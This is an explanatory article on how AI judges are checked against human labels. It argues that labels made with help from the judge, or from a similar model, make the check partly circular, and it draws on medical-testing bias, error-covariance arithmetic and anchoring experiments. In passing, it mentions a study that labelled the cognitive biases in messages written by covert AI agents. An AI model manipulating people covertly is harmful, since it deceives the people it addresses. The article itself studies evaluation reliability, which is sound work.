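# Circularity when AI-assisted human labels are used to validate AI judges

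## How an AI judge is checked against human labels

An AI judge is a language model that scores or labels the outputs of AI systems. Researchers use them to compare chatbots, screen training data and test whether a system's answers are accurate, tasks that people used to do. Judges make mistakes, so their users usually compare a judge's verdicts with labels that people gave to the same outputs, and take high agreement as evidence that the judge works. In recent years, however, people have begun to use language models to help them make those labels. If the helper is the judge itself, or a model with the same weaknesses, the comparison becomes partly circular, because the judge scores well by agreeing with labels that were influenced by its own verdicts or by similar mistakes.

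AI judges are now common, but many papers that use them don't report checking them against human ratings. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used an AI judge. In 2025, 46% used one and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% of that year's papers explicitly compared a judge with human ratings. (Language models extracted these counts. They matched human annotators on whether a paper made the comparison for 88.9% of a 90-paper sample.) Medicine looks only somewhat better. Of the 49 healthcare studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 13 used no human experts to validate the judge and another 21 used between one and four.

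### The task and the check

Many chatbots now retrieve documents and then write an answer that cites them, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A citation can look sound without supporting the sentence it follows, so AI judges often check whether it does. This task makes a good running example because the question is narrow and the evidence is in the cited source.

In the simplest version, the judge receives the sentence, the source and an instruction. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the template "Is the sentence supported by the article?", which the model must answer yes or no. Other judges give a score from 1 to 10 or pick the better of two answers.

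In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) ran the support task on a large scale. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a long-running evaluation exercise for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trains and pays human assessors. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, read one answer sentence and one cited passage at a time and returned "full support", "partial support" or "no support", with no explanation. The assessors used the same three levels. One answer about Taylor Swift stated that a past relationship had inspired her song "Dear John". The cited passage described Swift writing the song about the break-up, and both the assessor and GPT-4o chose full support.

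To validate a judge, researchers draw a sample of such pairs, have people label them, run the judge on the same pairs and count how many labels match. The person who labels is the rater, and the label treated as correct when scoring the judge is the reference label. Careful researchers also have a second person label some of the items, which shows how much people agree with each other. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), for example, one expert labelled 320 model responses using the codebook from the judge's prompt. A second expert then labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's.

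Users want to know judge accuracy, the share of items on which the judge matches the truth, but they can measure only the judge's agreement with labels, which also contain errors. Another sentence about Swift stated that she and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gave those ages, but the NIST assessor chose "no support" while GPT-4o chose "full support". On a second reading, Thakur and colleagues sided with GPT-4o, but scoring against the original label counts its verdict as an error. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that this weakness in validation affects the whole literature. Early work justified AI judges mainly by their correlation with human judgements, although researchers often collected those judgements with vague instructions and inconsistent definitions.

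### Percent agreement, Cohen's kappa and F1

Suppose a rater and a judge each label the same 100 sentences as supported or not supported, and each marks 70 as supported.

| | Rater: supported | Rater: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: supported | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Judge: not supported | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the two match: 64 + 24 = 88 out of 100, or 88%.

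That figure flatters the judge, because two labellers who both pass most sentences will often match by luck. If each passed 70% of the sentences at random, without reading them, both would say "supported" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of items and both would say "not supported" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 58%. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the remaining room the two labellers filled:

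κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.71

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that passed every sentence would match 70 of the 100 labels here, but its kappa would be 0.

Kappa also depends on the mix of items. If the rater and the judge each passed half of the sentences instead of 70%, chance agreement would fall to 50%, and the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76. Some researchers balance their samples this way. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used equal numbers of claims that one of the judges had marked supported and unsupported. Several judges then agreed with one of the two annotators on 80.4% to 90.2% of claims.

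Real validations often give results close to those in the worked table. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in model responses, the judge agreed with six annotators on 86.7% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.71. The annotators agreed with one another on 88.9%, with a kappa of 0.76. It makes sense to compare the judge's agreement with the agreement between humans, since a low kappa may reflect a hard task more than a poor judge. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the two experts reached a kappa of only 0.54 on one of the distinctions, so the judge's 0.52 on it looks respectable.

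*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews healthcare studies and reports a median agreement between AI judges and experts of 83% (13 studies, ranging from 66% to 96%) and a median kappa of 0.78 (10 studies). Measured agreement can depend heavily on the choice of reference label. In one case from the review, a judge matched at least one expert on 83% of items but the majority of experts on only 51%.

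Some studies report correlation instead, which is a weaker test. A judge that scored every answer one point too high would correlate perfectly with the raters but never agree with them. For this reason, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation only as a first screen, then compares each judge's kappa with the 0.801 between human annotators.

F1 is the harmonic mean of a judge's precision and recall on a single class. For the class "not supported", for example, precision is the share of the judge's "not supported" verdicts that the labels confirm, and recall is the share of sentences labelled "not supported" that the judge also marks "not supported". Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class.

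In the table, precision and recall for unsupported sentences are both 24/30, so F1 is 0.80. For supported sentences, both are 64/70, so F1 is 0.91, and macro-F1 is about 0.86. Developers use macro-F1 to choose judges as well as to check them. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which tests whether long answers stick to a supplied document, tried seven judge prompts against 402 human-labelled responses and kept the prompt with the best macro-F1 for each judge model. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which includes a later version of the benchmark, repeated the comparison on 320 private items when it updated the judges.

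All of these measures compare only the judge's labels and the human labels. If a rater copied some of the judge's verdicts, agreement, kappa and F1 would normally all rise. Kappa's correction for chance would not remove the gain, because that correction depends only on how often the judge and the rater each pass an item.

### Why raters now get help

One reason is the amount of text to read. TREC participants in 2024 could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence, and passages were typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. Thakur and colleagues could not have people read them all, so they restricted both the assessors and GPT-4o to the first citation, on 36 topics. The problem is much worse for longer outputs. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied research reports that AI agents write from many sources. They note that a single claim can take hours to verify and a report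 may contain hundreds of claims.

Raters also miss things. Errors in fluent text are often small, and Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers, most of them containing planted errors, among the items that PhD-level specialists were checking in their own fields. Without assistance, the specialists got 60.8% right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used a more ordinary task, labelling 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models as accurate or inaccurate. Online raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI rater with a search engine. A gap that large gives teams an obvious reason to show raters the model's work.

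The 2025 RAGTIME track at TREC tested systems that write cited reports from news in four languages. It needed 25,032 judgements of whether a document supported a sentence, but an error in assigning the work left 7,961 of them undone (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*). The organisers used an AI judge, GPT-5 Mini, to make the missing judgements after checking it on 1,000 sentence-document pairs that people had already labelled (precision 0.815, recall 0.814).

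A model that helps a rater in this way is an assistant, and the result is an assisted label, as opposed to the unaided label that a rater gives alone. In the support task the help can take several forms:

- A pre-filled verdict. The rater sees "partial support" already entered and confirms or changes it. Thakur and colleagues did this on 14 of their 36 topics, under the name "post-editing". An assistant may add a confidence figure, such as 65%.
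- A critique, meaning a text that points out possible flaws in the sentence, for example that the source gives a different date.
- An explanation of how the assistant reached its verdict. The assistant that Jain and colleagues built splits a sentence into separate claims and gives reasons for each. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), the explanations pick out the relevant parts of the evidence and describe how they bear on the verdict.
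- Retrieved evidence alone: search results and verbatim quotations, with no verdict attached.
- A second look at disputed items. People label first, and an item comes back only if a model disagrees. In the procedure of Huang and colleagues, the model must submit its evidence, and an expert decides whether that evidence beats the reasoning behind the existing label.

These forms differ widely in how strongly they point the rater towards an answer. For example, a quotation from the source leaves the decision more open than a pre-filled verdict does.

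### From assistant to reported score

The score that a study finally reports for its judge depends on every step in the making of the label:

```
item --> assistant (*) --> rater --> reference label --+


|--> agreement, kappa, F1
item --> AI judge (*) -------------> verdict ----------+
```

The asterisks mark the two places where the same model, or a similar one, can appear. With unaided labels, the upper line has no assistant, and the two lines meet only at the end. With assisted labels, the rater can carry the assistant's mistake into the reference label. If the judge makes the same mistake on the same item, the mistake counts as a success in the study.

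On the post-edited topics at TREC 2024, GPT-4o was both the assistant and the judge: assessors saw its label, and the study then compared their labels with GPT-4o's. Other studies have people review the judge's output directly. For *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), a human audit checked the judges' recorded verdicts on 272 items and confirmed 261 (96% agreement, kappa 0.94). In *AuthTrace* (2026), an annotator marked "agree" or "disagree" on 2,000 of a judge's decisions about evidence, and agreed with 91.2% of one kind and 88.4% of another. These figures are high compared with those in the healthcare reviews, but the tasks differ, so we can't tell from the figures alone how much of the agreement comes from having people review the judge's output.

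The overlap can be harder to spot when people edit a model's output before the same model uses it for scoring. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring method in which several models, including GPT-4.1, draft a list of facts that a good answer should contain. NIST assessors edit the list, and in one version of the method, GPT-4.1 then decides which of those facts each answer covers.

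Using one model to assist the human labelers and another as the judge doesn't rule out circularity, because models from different developers can make similar mistakes. The risk depends on whether the two models make the same errors, and their names are only a rough guide to that.

Some teams keep human labelling separate from the AI judge. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a person labelled 400 claims using the same information the judge had received, without seeing the judge's label or reasoning. To avoid bias, Lawrie and colleagues set out to collect human annotations for short reports without using a language model, but the dispatch error later forced them to fill part of the set by machine. Unaided labelling is slow, and on hard items it may produce worse labels than a rater with good help would. When do labels made with a model's help still provide an independent test of an AI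 judge?

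## What makes a human label independent of the judge it tests

A human label can test an AI judge independently if the two don't tend to make mistakes on the same items. More exactly, error independence means that, among items with the same true answer, the label is as likely to be wrong when the judge errs as when it doesn't. Suppose raters mislabel 20% of the sentences that aren't supported by their sources. If the labels are independent, raters also mislabel 20% of the unsupported sentences that the judge got wrong. If they mislabel 60% of those, a study will count many of the judge's mistakes as correct answers.

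Independence is different from accuracy. A rater who labelled sentences by tossing a coin would be wrong about half the time, but those errors would be independent of any judge's. A rater who was wrong on only 5% of sentences, but the same 5% as the judge, would be useless as a check, because the judge would score 100% against those labels despite its errors.

Agreement between raters doesn't establish that their labels are independent. Two raters who see the same wrong suggestion may both accept it, which raises their agreement without making either label more independent. Raters who work without any model's help can still disagree. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators judged the behaviour of AI agents without seeing any automated evaluator's output, and the paper calls their labels independent for that reason. On one of the three questions, whether an agent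 had complied with policy, their raw agreement rose from 65% to 74% after the first round, but kappa stayed at 0.31. Hiding the evaluators' output keeps annotators from copying it, but an annotator and an AI judge could still misread the same ambiguous policy in the same way.

Human involvement somewhere in the labeling does not by itself make a label independent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a code-quality benchmark with human scores for 15 of its 54 directories. The researchers tuned a strong model until it came within 0.3 of those scores on average, then used it to label the other 39. They acknowledge that, for most of the benchmark, they are measuring agreement with a calibrated model. In a less obvious case, a person approved every post-edited label at TREC 2024 but started from GPT-4o's answer.

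### The precedent from medical testing

Medical researchers faced this problem long before language models existed, because they also validate tests against diagnoses that may be wrong. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a test could look better than it was unless researchers interpreted the test and established the diagnosis independently of each other.

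*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) uses the term incorporation bias for studies in which a test's result helps determine the diagnosis it is supposed to predict. One study measured how well a blood test, troponin T, predicted major cardiac events, including heart attacks, which the study defined by a raised level of troponin T.

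Review bias arises when the experts who make the diagnosis can see the test result. Kohn and colleagues treat it as a form of incorporation bias and give the example of a heart failure study in which two cardiologists made the diagnosis from patients' charts, including chest X-rays. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure, but they argue that this shows only that the cardiologists gave heart size a lot of weight. A test result can also affect the diagnosis indirectly. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a positive test may lead an expert to search the other evidence more carefully for signs of disease. An assistant's "no support" verdict could similarly make a rater reread one passage closely and skim the next.

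A test and a diagnosis can also be wrong about the same patients even when each is made without knowledge of the other. Kohn and colleagues describe 212 patients with severe coughs, 27 of whom had whooping cough. A genetic test (PCR) detected 10 of the 27, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, was 37%. Bacterial culture, the traditional method, detected 8, and PCR was positive for 5 of those. A study that used culture as its reference would have estimated PCR's sensitivity at 62.5%, because the cases that culture missed were also harder for PCR to detect.

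Medical AI has inherited the problem. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of models that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them the reference label was a human reading of the same image that the model received, and in one more they could not determine where the label came from. They found no study in which the model's output had influenced the label. Instead, an X-ray often fails to show the disease, so the dentist and the model both miss it. One family of commercial software detected 92.3% of lesions when the reference was a reading of the same X-rays, but 47.9% when dentists had read three-dimensional scans without seeing the software's output. (The two studies also differed in size and patients, so the reference may not explain the whole gap.)

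Each of these problems has a counterpart in the validation of AI judges, and each needs a different remedy.

| Problem | In medical testing | With an AI judge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation bias | The test result is part of the diagnosis | The judge's verdict counts as a vote towards the reference label | Leave the judge out of the label |
| Review bias | The expert sees the test result first | The rater sees the judge's verdict first | Hide the verdict |
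| Errors from a shared source | The test and the expert rely on the same poor image | The judge and the rater rely on the same incomplete evidence | Give the rater evidence that the judge lacked |

Alkhattab and Bokhary also compared five reporting guidelines. All five call for researchers to describe their reference labels, but none calls for them to report whether those labels were independent of the test.

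### How shared errors change agreement

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy and *h* the labels' accuracy, both as proportions, and suppose there are only two possible labels, such as "supported" and "not supported". The judge and the label then match when both are right or both are wrong.

If their errors had nothing to do with each other, both would be wrong on (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) of the items. The excess joint error, *C*, is the amount by which the actual share differs from that. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, use the same measure, which is the covariance between the two sets of errors. So:

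both wrong = (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) + *C*

both right = *ah* + *C*

*C* appears in both lines because the two accuracies are fixed. If the judge and the rater make more of their mistakes together, there must also be more items on which both are right. Adding the lines gives:

agreement = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) + 2*C*

With three or more labels the judge and the rater can both be wrong and still disagree, so shared errors add less than this.

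*C* can be positive even if raters copied nothing. Suppose that half the sentences are supported, and that raters and judge each err on 10% of the supported sentences and 30% of the unsupported ones. Even if their errors are independent within each group, they will both be wrong on 5% of all sentences (the average of 1% and 9%), rather than the 4% expected from their overall error rates of 20%. It's therefore better to calculate *C* separately for supported and unsupported sentences where the data allow it.

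Suppose judge A is right on 80% of items and judge B on 90%. Raters working alone are right on 80%, and their errors are independent of both judges'. A's agreement with the labels is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and B's is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. A study that uses these labels ranks the judges correctly but understates both judges' accuracy, because it counts a judge as wrong whenever the judge is right and the rater is wrong. It also shrinks the gap between the judges from 10 points to 6.

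Suppose that A now assists the raters as well. With its help they are right on 95% of the items that A gets right and on 40% of the items that A gets wrong. Out of 100 items:

- A is right on 80, and the raters label 76 of these correctly.
- A is wrong on 20, and the raters label 8 of these correctly and 12 incorrectly.
- The labels are therefore right on 76 + 8 = 84 items, up from 80.
- A matches the labels on the 76 items where both are right and the 12 where both are wrong, so its agreement is 88%.

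If B's errors are still independent of the labels, its agreement is 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 77.2%.

| | True accuracy | Agreement with unaided labels (80% accurate) | Agreement with labels assisted by A (84% accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 68% | 88% |
| Judge B | 90% | 74% | 77.2% |

The assisted labels are more accurate, but they rank A above B even though B is the better judge. A and the labels are both wrong on 12% of items. If their errors were independent, this would be 0.2 × 0.16 = 3.2%, so the excess joint error, *C*, is 0.088. With labels of this accuracy and no excess joint error, B would lead by 6.8 points. Each point of excess adds two points to A's agreement with the labels, so A would overtake B once *C* passed 0.034, well below its actual value.

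*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found a similar result in simulations that compared two medical tests using an imperfect reference. The error in the estimated difference between the tests was often fairly small. It was large only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's errors and the other test's errors did not. Judges A and B are in this position when A assists the human labelers.

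### The circularity argument

The case against assisted labels can now be set out in steps:

1. Agreement with a label shows that a judge is accurate only if the label's errors are neither copied from the judge nor shared with it.
2. Raters who see an assistant's output take over some of its errors.
3. The judge makes the same errors as the assistant.
4. Agreement with assisted labels therefore overstates the judge's accuracy.

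Each step is open to a serious objection.

**Labels don't have to be independent if they are nearly perfect.** Agreement exceeds accuracy by the share of items on which judge and label are both wrong, minus the share on which only the label is wrong. Neither share can be larger than the label's own error rate. If 99% of the labels are correct, agreement must therefore be within one point of the judge's accuracy, however the raters reached their answers. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes close to this. Its model-written labels matched human labels on 97.5% of 3,212 samples, and its formula for correcting the remainder assumes, in effect, that *C* is zero. If that assumption is wrong, it matters little, because replacing the model's labels with human ones could change a measured accuracy on those samples by at most 2.5 points.

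This reply is sound, but it covers only easy tasks. If the labels are as unreliable as those from the unaided raters in the study by Jain and colleagues, agreement could be off by up to 25 points.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel et al., 2025) warns of a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people approve a model's labels without scrutiny. But people also reject bad suggestions, and a good critique may help them catch an error they would have missed alone. Raters and models also often fail on the same hard items, so some of the errors raters share with an assistant would have occurred without it. The important question is whether, on balance, raters do worse with the assistant than without it on the items it gets wrong.

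Shi and colleagues measured this with 416 raters and 3,957 questions related to AI safety. One of their assistants, built on Google's Gemini, split a question into parts and usually filled in the answers for the rater to check. Committees of three raters were right on 62.5% of the questions without help and 64.5% with it. But on the questions Gemini got wrong when answering alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. I calculate from these figures that excess joint error rose from about 0.10 to about 0.16. An assistant built on Anthropic's Sonnet, which offered three candidate answers in random order, produced a similar fall, from 36.7% to 20.6%.

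These were comparisons between separate groups, and Shi and colleagues could not show that they had assigned raters at random, so assistance may not account for the whole drop. Still, the pattern matches the worked example, with labels that were slightly better overall but shared more errors with the model. The starting value of 0.10 means that unaided labels weren't fully independent of the model either, so a fair comparison measures how much dependence assistance adds.

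A judge shares the assistant's errors almost by definition when the same model does both jobs with the same prompt and evidence. A different judge may be right where the assistant was wrong. The errors that raters copied from the assistant then count against the judge, so its agreement with the labels tends to understate its accuracy, as B's did. The assumption of shared errors is therefore the weakest step in the general argument, and it has to be checked for each pair of models. Using models from different developers does not ensure that their errors differ. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's errors correlated more strongly with Gemini's (0.60) than either model's did with those of human raters (0.41).

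Agreement with the labels does not always overstate a judge's accuracy, even if every earlier step holds. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) showed in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* that shared errors increase agreement but that the resulting estimate of accuracy can still be too low. Suppose that judge A and a set of labels are each 80% accurate and are both wrong on 8% of items, twice the 4% expected by chance. Their agreement is 76%, which is higher than the 68% that independent labels would give but lower than A's true accuracy. It is lower because the labels are wrong on 12% of items that A got right, which is more than the 8% on which both are wrong.

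The direction of the bias can differ between types of item. In one of Walter and colleagues' examples, a test and its reference each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 (specificity is the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears), and their errors are moderately correlated. A study would then underestimate the test's sensitivity if the disease were rare and overestimate it if the disease were common, and the reverse would hold for specificity. When the dependence is strong, the overestimate can be large. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical case in which a test detects 80% of infections but appears to detect 96%, because it tends to miss the same patients as the reference.

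Errors shared by a judge and the human labels always raise their agreement above what it would be if the labels were equally accurate but independent. They also favour that judge over rivals that don't share them. But agreement exceeds the judge's true accuracy only if these shared errors outnumber the cases where the label is wrong and the judge is right.

A biased study may still be informative if researchers know the direction of the bias. Kohn and colleagues give the example of X-rays used to find faults in shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The neurosurgeons who made the final diagnosis had used the X-rays, which should have made the X-rays look more sensitive than they were. The X-rays still looked inadequate, so doctors could safely conclude that a normal X-ray doesn't rule out a fault. Likewise, if a judge does badly against labels it helped to produce, its users probably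 have good reason to reject it, but they learn much less if it does well.

### Cases that strain the definition

**An assistant that only fetches documents** gives the rater no verdict to copy. Shi and colleagues consider this kind of help a promising starting point, citing Jain and colleagues' finding that raters relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its evidence without its verdict. But the choice of documents can still lead the rater and the judge to the same error. Suppose both must decide whether a claim about a drug is true, and both receive the same search results, which omit a later trial that refuted the claim. Both may well accept it, even if the rater never sees the judge's verdict.

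Whether it matters that the rater and the judge see the same material depends on the question. When the task is to decide whether a cited passage supports a sentence, both should read that passage, because it determines the right answer. Alkhattab and Bokhary draw a similar distinction in dentistry. A dentist's reading of an X-ray is an adequate reference for testing whether a model can find dark areas on X-rays, but not whether it can find disease. Even in the support task, an assistant that picks quotations out of a long passage could leave out the decisive line, and the rater would have to read the rest to notice.

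If the assistant is never wrong, a rater could copy its every verdict and the labels would still pass the test of error independence, since they would contain no errors for the judge to share. In the formula, *h* is 1 and *C* is 0, so agreement equals the judge's accuracy. This is the right result because the definition concerns errors, and copying a correct answer doesn't distort the measurement.

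Nobody can tell from the assisted labels whether the assistant is accurate. If the assistant, A, is also the judge and raters copy everything, agreement is 100% whether A is perfect or right only 80% of the time. Someone has to check A against labels that it did not influence. In the 80% case, wholesale copying would also put any better judge at a disadvantage. Judge B, at 90% accuracy, would score 74% while A scored 100%. Dietz and colleagues quote the information-retrieval researcher Ian Soboroff as saying that letting a model write the reference data makes that model "a ceiling on performance".

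**A matter of opinion** is harder, because it may be unclear what would make a label wrong. Suppose a rater prefers the first of two chatbot replies, then switches to the second after reading a model's critique of the first. The rater may have noticed a real fault, or may have been persuaded to give up a sound preference. The quantities *a*, *h* and *C* have no definite values until the researchers say whose opinion they want to measure, and under what conditions. If they want to know what users prefer on a normal reading, the change is an error, and a judge based on the same model will probably make the same error. If they want the opinion people reach after considering the arguments, the assisted label may be more valid than the unassisted one.

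Some researchers avoid the ambiguity by defining the correct label as a particular person's preference. In one set of 800 items used by Shi and colleagues, the task is to pick the better of two replies, and the correct answer is the one preferred by the person in the original conversation. An outside rater can then be wrong, with or without help. That approach doesn't work when the aim is to record how opinions vary across a population. Dietz and colleagues worry that evaluation by language models will favour dominant perspectives and penalise unusual but valid answers. If many raters see the same model's critique, their labels could converge in the same way. The raters would agree more with one another, and the judge would agree more with them, even though the users they are meant to represent would still disagree.

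Many real tasks mix fact and opinion. Whether a passage gives Joe Jonas's age is a matter of fact, but assessors at TREC also had to decide where "partial support" ends and "full support" begins. An assessor who kept GPT-4o's "partial support" label may have noticed a missing detail or may simply have adopted GPT-4o's boundary between the two, and the recorded label is the same either way.

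## Agreement gained when raters see the judge's own verdict

Circularity is most direct when the assistant and the judge are the same model, and some new work still validates models this way. *How Far Did They Go?* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2026) used a language model to label the cognitive biases at work in messages by covert AI agents. Two annotators marked the model's labels right or wrong on 400 instances. The reference label was the model's label, flipped wherever the annotator had marked it wrong. The kappas between model and annotator ranged from 0.715 to 1.000 across types of bias. Those figures may well reflect the model's accuracy, but an annotator who approved every label without reading the messages would also have produced a perfect kappa.

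### Anchoring and persuasion

Anchoring is the tendency for a person's judgement to shift towards a value they have already been shown. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which looks for the same effect in models, traces the idea to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described how people's numerical estimates drift towards the first number they see, even when it is uninformative. One proposed mechanism is that people start from the visible value and adjust too little. In the support task, an assessor who finds "partial support" already entered may look for a reason to change it, find nothing decisive and leave it. The same assessor might have chosen "no support" on a blank form.

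An anchor pulls raters towards a suggestion whether or not it is right, but a good reason moves them mainly towards the truth because they can check it. For example, if an assistant points out that the source gives a different date, the rater can look up the date and will reject the point if it is false.

A rater who can't decide about a passage may also accept a bare verdict because they know the model is usually right, and they will probably make fewer mistakes by doing so. Although this isn't a bias, it harms independence just as anchoring does, because the label will be wrong whenever the model is.

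Time pressure also seems to matter. In an experiment reported in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), participants were told that an AI was 85% accurate, although it was right on only 66.5% of the test cases. They had between 10 and 25 seconds per case, and on some cases the AI was wrong but they knew enough to correct it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) cite this work as evidence that anchoring grows when people have less time to decide.

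### Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's experiment

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's score rises when raters see its suggestions. They pre-registered the experiment, meaning that they filed their plan in advance, and recruited 410 crowd workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. (The abstract in the conference proceedings gives 350 workers.)

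The workers read excerpts from recorded community conversations and ticked every theme that applied. The main set was 200 quotes from 2022 discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccine decisions, with 20 themes to choose from. A second set of 200 quotes, from discussions in Boston before the 2021 mayoral election, had 41 themes and served as a partial replication. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

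Each worker did one version of the task. In the control version they saw only the quote. In the others they also saw labels suggested by a model, in one of three forms:

- a list headed "Suggested tags" under the quote
- the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- highlighting on the suggested options in the answer form.

The suggestions came from OpenAI's GPT-4, except in a repeat of the plain-list version, which used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Workers could ignore the suggestions.

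Many suggestions were plausible without being clearly right. In the quote on one sample screen, a speaker praises a place for its children's activities and jobs. The suggested tag is "Employers", which the codebook reserves for people who mention their workplace as a factor in a health decision. The speaker mentions no such decision, so a strict rater would reject the tag, but someone else might understandably accept it. When raters worked alone, a majority gave this tag to only 8 of the 200 quotes.

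| New York quotes | Unaided labels | Assisted labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's average F1 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama's average F1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4's suggestions chosen by at least 3 of 5 raters | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's suggestions chosen by at least 4 of 5 raters | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4's suggestions chosen by all 5 raters | 8% | 28–38% |

The F1 scores come from the plain-list version, with each model scored against labels from raters it had assisted. The models' own labels were the same in both columns, so the gain came entirely from changes in the human labels. GPT-4's F1 rose on 19 of the 20 themes and Llama's on all 20. GPT-4's largest rise was on "Health Education & Support", from 0.20 to 0.76. Its score stayed at 0.81 on "Discussion of post-pandemic future", where it already agreed well with the unaided raters.

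Raters readily adopted GPT-4's suggestions in all three formats, including the one that disclosed their source. The format had more effect on how often raters were unanimous. When the suggested labels were already highlighted, all five raters chose the same 38% of them, compared with 8% when raters saw no suggestions.

The suggestions didn't make people faster. Workers averaged 54 seconds per New York quote without help, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions and 91 seconds with Llama's. Assisted workers also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the extra time. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but their added confidence isn't evidence that their labels were better. Their scores on simple questions that tested understanding didn't change significantly, so they were probably still reading.

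The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about New Yorkers. Without them, a majority of raters found the motive "Basing decisions on data" in 4 quotes, which made it the rarest of the three personal motives in the codebook. When raters could see GPT-4's list, a majority found it in 19 quotes, and it tied for second place.

### GPT-4o's labels at TREC 2024

Schroeder and colleagues deliberately chose a subjective task. The support task studied by Thakur and colleagues leaves less room for interpretation, but agreement was also much higher there when assessors could see the label from the judge, GPT-4o. On 22 topics, NIST assessors made 6,742 judgements from scratch, and their labels exactly matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time. On 14 other topics, the assessors made 4,165 judgements with GPT-4o's label in view, and exact agreement was 72%. Kappa, calculated from the published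 counts, was about 0.33 in the first condition and 0.57 in the second.

Assessors saw only GPT-4o's label, with no explanation, so its reasoning could not have persuaded them. The label could still have prompted them to reread the passage.

The published breakdown also allows a calculation of how often assessors matched each of GPT-4o's three labels.

| GPT-4o's label | Assessor matched it, from scratch | Assessor matched it, label in view |
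|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 76% | 84% |

The difference is largest for "partial support", the category with the vaguest boundaries. Assessors who saw GPT-4o's label still overruled its most serious errors, choosing "no support" where it had chosen "full support" on 6.3% of pairs, compared with 5.9% when assessors worked from scratch. Anchoring would produce roughly this pattern, since a suggestion should have most influence where several answers seem defensible. Sensible deference would also produce it, if assessors were unsure where partial support begins and took GPT-4o's label as guidance.

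The two conditions covered different topics, so the comparison can't show how much of the 16-point difference came from displaying the label. The 14 post-edited topics may have been easier. GPT-4o's labels are slight evidence of this, since it used "partial support" on 32% of pairs in those topics and 36% in the others. But this difference in labels accounts for only about one point, because agreement on the post-edited topics would have been about 57% if assessors had matched each type of label as often as they did from scratch. The passages could also have been clearer, or the assessors more inclined to read them as GPT-4o did, and the label counts don't measure either possibility.

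The large number of judgements doesn't solve this problem, because judgements on one topic share a query and often draw on similar sources. In effect, the comparison is between 22 topics and 14. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment is much smaller, but it is better evidence of cause because it used the same quotes with and without suggestions. A firmer result for the support task would require hiding GPT-4o's label on a random half of the sentence-passage pairs within every topic.

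### Why agreement among raters rises too

Raters who have all seen the same suggestion may agree because they share its mistakes, so their agreement is no longer good evidence that the labels are sound.

Suppose a task has two possible answers, each rater is right 80% of the time, a model is also right 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The raters then see the model's answer. On a random half of the items, each rater copies it without checking, and judges the rest as before.

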